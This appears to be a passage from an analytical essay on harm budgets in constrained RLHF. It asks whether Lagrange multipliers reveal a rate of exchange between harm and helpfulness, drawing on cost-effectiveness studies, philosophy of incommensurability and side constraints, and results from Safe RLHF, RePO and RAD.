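The revealed-valuation argument is weakest where many budgets coexist. In *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness*, Tengs and colleagues (1995) collected published estimates for 587 ways of preventing early deaths in the United States and standardized them as net cost per year of life saved. Some interventions saved more money than they cost, while others cost more than $10 billion per life-year. The median was $19,000 for medical interventions, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxins.

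If these figures reflected what Americans think a year of life is worth, a year lost to a toxin would be worth about 147 times as much to them as a year lost to a treatable disease. People mind some risks more than others, particularly risks that others impose on them, so a difference in this direction is credible, but not one this large. A more ordinary explanation is that separate agencies worked under separate laws and no one compared the results.

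Two features of the data limit what one can infer about existing rules. The estimates cover whole interventions, so they are closer to average costs than to the cost of the last life-year saved under a given limit. Some of the interventions had also not been put into practice at all. A follow-up by Tengs and colleagues at Harvard, published by the National Center for Policy Analysis, added expert estimates of how fully each of 185 interventions had been implemented.

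The follow-up also used the differences to estimate how many more life-years the same money could save. The 185 interventions cost about $21.4 billion a year and saved about 592,000 life-years. Spending that money on the most cost-effective of them could have saved 1,230,000. That would be better whether a life-year is worth $20,000 or $2 million, because the total cost is the same.

This agreement matters because explicit valuations were hardly more consistent. Vaupel (1981) reviewed 24 benefit-cost studies that put a dollar value on a life saved. Most used the earnings a person would have lost and some used willingness to pay, and the single estimates ranged from $55,000 to $7 million. Policymakers could therefore have found expert support for widely different rates of substitution.

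### Using the price without a theory of worth

The most secure use of harm multipliers is to compare them in this way. Suppose a developer runs two products with equal traffic, and users of both ask only the locked-door question. One has a harm budget of 0.5 and a multiplier of 6, and the other has a budget of 2 and a multiplier of 1. Moving half a point of budget from the second product to the first gives budgets of 1 and 1.5, and raises average helpfulness across the two from 5 to 6.25 with the same total harm. The developer can see that the original budgets were wasteful without knowing what harm is worth.

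Health economists make the same comparison with programmes instead of products. Bangor University's *Why raising NHS spending on new drugs by 25% is the wrong decision* (2026) cites research from York estimating that £3 billion spent on preventing disease could yield 618,000 QALYs, about three times as many as the same sum spent on treatment. That is roughly £4,900 per QALY for prevention and £14,600 for treatment. If both estimates are sound, they clearly favour moving money from treatment to prevention, but they don't show how much to move, because £3 billion is far from a marginal change.

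The comparison requires the same unit of harm in both products, which a shared scoring model does not guarantee when the users differ. If one product is for schoolchildren, the developer may want the higher multiplier there because the same score stands for a worse outcome. Unequal shadow prices are evidence of inconsistency only when nobody can give a reason for them. NICE, for example, has long accepted higher costs per QALY for some treatments at the end of life, openly justifying this as an exception.

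The shadow price also shows how much would be lost by tightening a limit. The Department of Health and Social Care estimates such a loss in the main part of its 2026 assessment of branded medicines pricing, which considers a cut in the rebates that drug companies pay. The cut would leave the NHS about £7.5 million poorer over three years. At £15,000 per QALY, patients lose about 503 QALYs. Ministers could see the size of the loss from this calculation, but still had to judge whether to accept it, and they went ahead for the sake of a stable pricing system. A developer can likewise estimate how much helpfulness a tighter harm limit would sacrifice, provided the change is small or the multiplier is known at both ends. When the average harm of Chittepu and colleagues' selected responses fell from −4.376 to −4.519, a step of 0.143, the multiplier rose from 1.66 to 17.37. The step therefore reduced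 helpfulness by between 0.24 and 2.48 points, if both selections were made from the same sets of responses. Because that range is wide, the developer should measure the loss directly before tightening the limit further.

Finally, an unexpected multiplier is a reason to reconsider the budget. If the setter's rate of substitution is 2, a slightly larger budget would be better when the multiplier is 6, and a slightly smaller one would be better when it is 1. The setter has to supply the rate of substitution, and few developers have such a number ready. But most can say which of two policies they would rather release, and they can use a multiplier far from what they expected to decide which pairs to compare first.

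## Whether a finite price shows that harm may be traded

Someone who rejects the revealed-valuation argument may still think a finite multiplier λ* proves that harm and helpfulness are commensurable, meaning that a common unit can measure both. On this view, we may learn little about anyone's values from the size of λ*, but if training exchanges a point of harm for 6 points of helpfulness, then some amount of helpfulness must make up for a point of harm, and the only open question is how much.

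A finite shadow price doesn't show that harm may be traded, because a limit generally has a shadow price whenever it prevents some gain, whatever the reason for the limit. Suppose a surgeon has five patients who will die without transplants, and a healthy visitor whose organs would save them. The surgeon refuses to kill anyone for organs. Breaking this rule once would save five patients, so its shadow price is five patients per killing. The surgeon can calculate this number and still refuse, and would also refuse if it were ten. The shadow price measures the gain the rule prevents, but it doesn't determine whether anyone may break the rule.

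The philosopher Robert Nozick called such rules side constraints. University at Buffalo's *Module 19* cites his contrast between them and a "utilitarianism of rights", which aims to keep the total number of violations low. Someone who holds that view would kill one person to prevent two killings, while someone who accepts a side constraint would not.

A developer can build a side constraint into training by forbidding certain responses. Suppose the developer in the locked-door example forbids full instructions on principle and sets no other limit. Without a KL penalty, the best policy always gives the cautious answer, which scores 6. Allowing full answers 1 per cent of the time would raise the average score by 0.03 points, so the ban has a shadow price of 3 points per full answer. The developer can publish this figure and still refuse to allow a full answer, however many points it would add.

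Critics of Nozick doubt that side constraints are absolute. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) argues that he slides from "to some extent" to "entirely". *Nozick’s Libertarian Theory of Justice* allows exceptions by distinguishing between infringing a right and violating it. Lightly striking someone infringes a right, but may not violate it if the blow is necessary to save millions of lives. Allowing exceptions to a rule doesn't make its shadow price an acceptable rate of exchange. If the surgeon would break the rule only to save a million people, a price of five means only that the case is far below the threshold.

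### Common units and comparisons

Philosophers use "incommensurable" in more than one sense. In *Introduction*, which opens a collection on the subject, Chang reserves the word for things that no common scale of units can measure precisely, and uses "incomparable" for things that cannot be compared at all. Things without a common unit may still be comparable, since one act can be morally better than another without being better by 2.34 units.

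λ* does not supply a common unit of value. A car that covers 15 kilometres per litre links distance to petrol at a definite rate, but this doesn't make distance and petrol two amounts of the same good. In the same way, λ* links two scores through what a particular set of policies can achieve.

Joseph Raz uses "incommensurable" for what Chang calls incomparable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, he applies it to two options when neither is better and they are not equally good. His example is a choice between equally successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither seems better, but they don't seem equally good, because a slightly higher salary for the lawyer would not settle the choice.

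A developer could have the same difficulty comparing a model that always gives the cautious answer (helpfulness 6, harm 1) with one that always gives the full answer (helpfulness 9, harm 4). The developer might think neither is better, and still think so if the second model's helpfulness rose to 9.1. No exact rate of substitution fits this view, because with an exact rate any small improvement would break a tie. Training would still give λ* = 1 for any harm budget between 1 and 4, because the calculation uses only the scores and the attainable policies.

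Chang holds that every comparison is relative to some value, which she calls the covering value. For instance, cheese is better than chalk as a housewarming gift. The combined score r − λ*c can rank any two responses, but only by the training objective. Judging whether a model is fit to release requires a different covering value.

Chang doubts that anything is incomparable. Mozart is plainly more creative than a very bad painter, and one can imagine a series of slightly better painters leading from that painter to Michelangelo. It is hard to see at which step the comparison with Mozart would fail. Help and harm can also be easy to compare. A warning that two medicines are fatal together is plainly worth having, even if the answer includes a rude phrase. So help and harm can't be incomparable merely because they are different kinds of thing. But Chang's argument supports comparing things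 without supplying a common unit for measuring them. She also argues that two things can be "on a par", which is different from one being better or worse than the other or the two being equal.

Chang reports that Elizabeth Anderson thinks some goods have a higher status than others, so weighing money against friendship is a mistake. One could likewise hold that a stranger's safety has a higher status than a user's convenience. Anderson thinks norms of rationality can still justify a choice between incomparable options. Raz thinks reason can leave several options eligible, and the person simply picks one. A developer who chose a harm budget in either way would not have judged that a point of harm is worth λ* points of helpfulness.

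Chang objects that people who choose between incomparable options can end up worse off through a series of reasonable choices. Suppose a developer cannot compare a model scoring 7 for helpfulness and 2 for harm with one scoring 6 and 1, and swaps the first for the second. The developer then cannot compare the second with one scoring 6.9 and 2.1, and swaps again. The last model is less helpful and more harmful than the first. Training under a harm budget prevents this outcome without a common unit of value if it finds the best policy, since no attainable policy is then better on both scores.

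### Tolerated errors and permitted harm

The surgeon's limit is zero, but a harm budget often allows some harm. A developer who sets τ = 2 in the locked-door example could have set τ = 0 and had a model that always refuses. Instead, the developer accepts a full answer one time in three because full answers are more helpful. A developer who treated this harm as a side constraint would not do that. This is a better argument that harm may be traded than the one from a finite price, because it relies on what the developer chose to allow.

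One reply is that tolerating unavoidable errors differs from permitting harm for gain. A hospital laboratory may use a test that gives one wrong result in a thousand because no better test exists. It would switch to a perfect test if one appeared at the same cost, so it doesn't regard the wrong results as an allowance to use up. A developer may similarly set a harm budget above zero because no available training method removes all harm.

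The locked-door model at τ = 2 doesn't fit this description. It could refuse every time, so none of its full answers are errors. Training with an adjustable multiplier also lowers λ when average harm falls below the budget, which moves the model towards more harmful responses if they are more helpful.

LARA, Chittepu and colleagues' method for choosing among finished responses, also permits harm in exchange for helpfulness. They describe its limit as a soft constraint. With λ = 0.6, a response with r = 6 and c = 3 scores 4.2, while one with r = 2 and c = −3 scores 3.8, so LARA would pick the unsafe response even though a safe one was available. Huang and colleagues also permitted this exchange when they set a negative safety margin.

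Safe RLHF partly fits the idea of tolerated error. Dai and colleagues first stated a limit on every response and then replaced it with a limit on average harm to make training tractable, which suggests that they saw the remaining unsafe responses as errors. But their algorithm lowers λ when average harm is below the budget. Peng and colleagues propose training that fits the idea better, because it penalises every unsafe response and never relaxes the penalty.

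The distinction doesn't settle what is acceptable, because people permit avoidable risks for gain every day. Someone who drives to a concert puts pedestrians at risk for an evening's pleasure. McCarthy, in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, holds that people may impose some risks on others without their consent, but must in at least some cases compensate those they harm. Permitting such risks doesn't require a rate of exchange between pleasure and injury.

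Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, notes that many philosophers accept a right not to be put at risk, but that attempts to define it run into notorious puzzles. He proposes distinguishing how probable a harm is from how abnormal it would be. In the second sense, a full answer is normal from a model that has learned to give one a third of the time, but a harmful answer from a model trained to avoid all of them would call for an explanation, such as an attack or a mistake in the cost model.

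### Absolute priority for safety

Someone who gives safety absolute priority first finds the policies with the least harm and then chooses the most helpful of these. No gain in helpfulness makes up for extra harm, so this person has no finite rate of substitution. The multiplier may still be finite, depending on the training problem. As the budget approaches zero, the multiplier stays at 6 in the three-response example and grows without limit in the two-response example.

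The KL penalty causes this difference, and the severity of the harm does not affect it. The price would still grow without limit if the harm in the two-response example were a mild swear word, and it would still be 6 if the harm in the three-response example were a death. Whether the price is finite therefore does not show whether people may trade harm for helpfulness.

Slater's condition always fails when the budget equals the least attainable harm, so a finite multiplier may not exist there. In the two-response example with β = 1 and τ = 0, the dual function is:

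g(λ) = ln(0.5 + 0.5 · e^(2 − λ))

| λ | g(λ) | Share of prompts on which the model complies |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 50% |
| 5 | −0.6446 | 4.7% |
| 10 | −0.6928 | 0.03% |

A model that always refuses has a helpfulness score of 0 and a KL penalty of ln 2, so V(0) is −0.6931. The dual bound approaches this value as λ rises but never reaches it, so there is no duality gap, but no finite λ is optimal.

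A computer search can hide the lack of a finite price. Chittepu and colleagues search for LARA's multiplier between zero and an upper limit, Λ, partly because the best λ may not be finite. With a budget of zero in the two-response example, their search would return Λ, so a reported price of 20 could just be the limit the developer chose.

In the three-response example, absolute priority at τ = 0 and a fixed penalty of 7 per point of harm both lead the model to refuse every time. They differ only if a better response becomes available. If an answer with r = 10 and c = 1 were added, its combined score under the fixed penalty would be 3, so the model would give that answer, whereas under absolute priority it would still refuse.

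Absolute priority is hard to apply because almost every useful answer carries some risk. Suppose one cake recipe in ten million leads to a burnt hand, and refusing to give a recipe harms nobody. Absolute priority would then require the model to refuse. A defender could ignore risks below some threshold, but small risks add up. If each of 1,000 answers independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of injuring someone, the chance of at least one injury is 63 per cent. Limiting the total risk would solve this problem, but that limit is again a harm budget above zero, and its price is finite whenever some policy keeps the total risk strictly below the limit.

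### Rare, severe harm

People who accept some trade between harm and helpfulness may still object to basing it on average harm. Suppose every response from policy A has a harm score of 1, while policy B's responses score 100 one time in a hundred and 0 otherwise. Both policies average 1, so they have the same harm penalty under any multiplier λ. But if 1 stands for a bruise and 100 for a death, few people would consider the two policies equally harmful.

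Peng and colleagues propose Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), which limits the harm of each response instead of the average harm. It trains the model on helpfulness alone for safe responses, and on helpfulness minus λ times harm for unsafe ones, with the difference divided by 1 + λ as in Safe RLHF. After each batch, λ rises in proportion to the average harm score, with safe responses counted as zero. λ never falls, and Peng and colleagues cap it so that it does not grow too quickly.

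They tested RePO on two small open models, using both the cost model and GPT-4 to judge whether responses were safe:

| Starting model | Training | Average harm score | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
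| Llama-3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The two trained Alpaca models have similar average harm scores, but the Safe RLHF model gives more than twice as many responses classified as unsafe using the cost model. RePO also raised Alpaca's helpfulness score by 1.01, while Safe RLHF lowered it by 0.71. The comparison isn't a clean test of limits on each response, because the Safe RLHF model was released by its developers and other differences in training may have contributed. Peng and colleagues trained both Llama models themselves, but RePO also reached a much lower average harm score there, which could account for part of the gain in safety.

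RePO's λ is not a shadow price. Peng and colleagues describe it as a penalty rather than a Lagrange multiplier, and they do not rely on strong duality because limits on every response may not satisfy Slater's condition. The final value of λ depends on how much harm the model produced during training. Suppose each batch raises λ by 0.01 times the average excess harm, which is 2 for the first 100 batches and 0.5 for the next 400. Over those 500 batches, λ rises by 4. A model that took longer to learn the same behaviour would end with a higher λ, unless λ had already reached its cap.

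Limits on individual responses can have shadow prices, but each forbidden response has its own price. If the locked-door model may only refuse and there is no KL penalty, the price is 6 points per cautious answer and 9 per full answer. With a KL penalty, both prices are infinite if the reference model sometimes gives these answers.

In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) kept a single constraint but applied it to the whole distribution of harm scores. Their method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), compares the trained model's harm scores with the reference model's at each quantile. The 90 per cent quantile, for example, is the score that 90 per cent of responses do not exceed. If one model's score is at least as low as the other's at every quantile, the relation between them is called first-order stochastic dominance.

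RAD requires the weighted sum of the improvements across the quantiles to be at least κ, and the developer chooses the weights. One choice gives conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 1 per cent. This average is 1 for policy A and 100 for policy B, so a fixed penalty per point of CVaR would be a hundred times as large for B as for A.

The requirement is weaker than stochastic dominance, because quantiles that get worse do not reduce the total improvement. Suppose every response from the reference model has a harm score of 1, while the trained model's responses score −10 in 99 per cent of cases and 100 in the rest. With equal weights, the total improvement is 0.99 × 11 = 10.89, which meets a requirement of 10 even though the worst responses are far more harmful. The model would fail a requirement that average harm fall by 10, since the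 average falls by only 9.9. Chittepu and colleagues' guarantee of lower risk applies in full only if no quantile gets worse. They say this is typically close to true by the end of training.

They tested seven weightings on Qwen2.5-3B, another small open model, with three training runs each and κ = 10. For comparison, they trained Safe RLHF with a budget of −10, since the reference model's average harm score was about 0. The cost model judged 55 per cent of the reference model's responses safe, compared with 93 per cent for Safe RLHF. Among the seven weightings, CVaR reached 97 per cent, four others 94 to 96 per cent, equal weights 92 per cent and a weighting around a single quantile 88 per cent. Limiting the distribution therefore did not always make the model safer than Safe RLHF did.

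The CVaR model's worst responses were less harmful than Safe RLHF's, but its average harm was higher and it was less helpful. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts, GPT-4o-mini judged the CVaR model's responses less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 28.6 per cent of comparisons and more harmful in 24.9 per cent, a gap smaller than the variation between runs. An exponential weighting, which counts every quantile but gives the worst ones more weight, did better. Its responses were judged less harmful in 28.0 per cent of comparisons and more harmful in 19.9 per cent, and it roughly matched Safe RLHF's helpfulness.

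RAD still has one multiplier, but it is a price on κ, the required improvement. A point of improvement means something different under each weighting, so multipliers from different weightings are not comparable. The penalty for a response also depends on the policy's other responses. A response with a harm score of 1 doesn't affect the CVaR if the worst 1 per cent of the policy's responses all score 100, but it does if every other response scores 0, because it is then the worst one.

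### Gains to users and harms to other people

Neither kind of limit accounts for who bears the harm. A patient who asks about the dose of their own medicine gets the answer and runs the risk. When someone asks how to open a locked door, they get the answer, but a householder may be burgled. If both prompts share a budget and λ* is 2, training counts a point of harm to the patient the same as a point of harm to the householder, and two points of helpfulness to any user offset either one.

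Nozick's case for side constraints depends on this difference between people. Econlib's *Rights, Restrictions, and Reality* quotes his complaint that using someone as a tool ignores that "his is the only life he has". A benefit to a thousand users doesn't compensate the householder. A developer persuaded by this can set separate budgets for harm to users and harm to others, each with its own multiplier, but each budget would still add up harms to different people.

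Some economists use the compensation test, which Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939, to defend adding gains and losses across people. A change passes if those who gain could compensate those who lose and still be better off. Suppose 1,000 users would each pay £5 for the full answer about locks, and the answers lead to one burglary that costs a householder £2,000. The users could cover the loss and still have £3,000 worth of benefit left.

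Critics object that the test doesn't require users to pay the householder, who can be left worse off even when a policy passes. If the users did compensate the householder in full, nobody would be worse off and the test would be unnecessary. The test also counts a pound the same for rich and poor, and no payment can compensate someone who has died. λ* doesn't show that a policy passes even this test, because neither score measures how much users would pay or how much compensation the householder would need.

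Actual compensation would answer the first objection, and McCarthy thinks people owe it in some cases. But someone would have to trace the burglary to the model's answer, and the householder is unlikely to know how the burglar learned to open the door.
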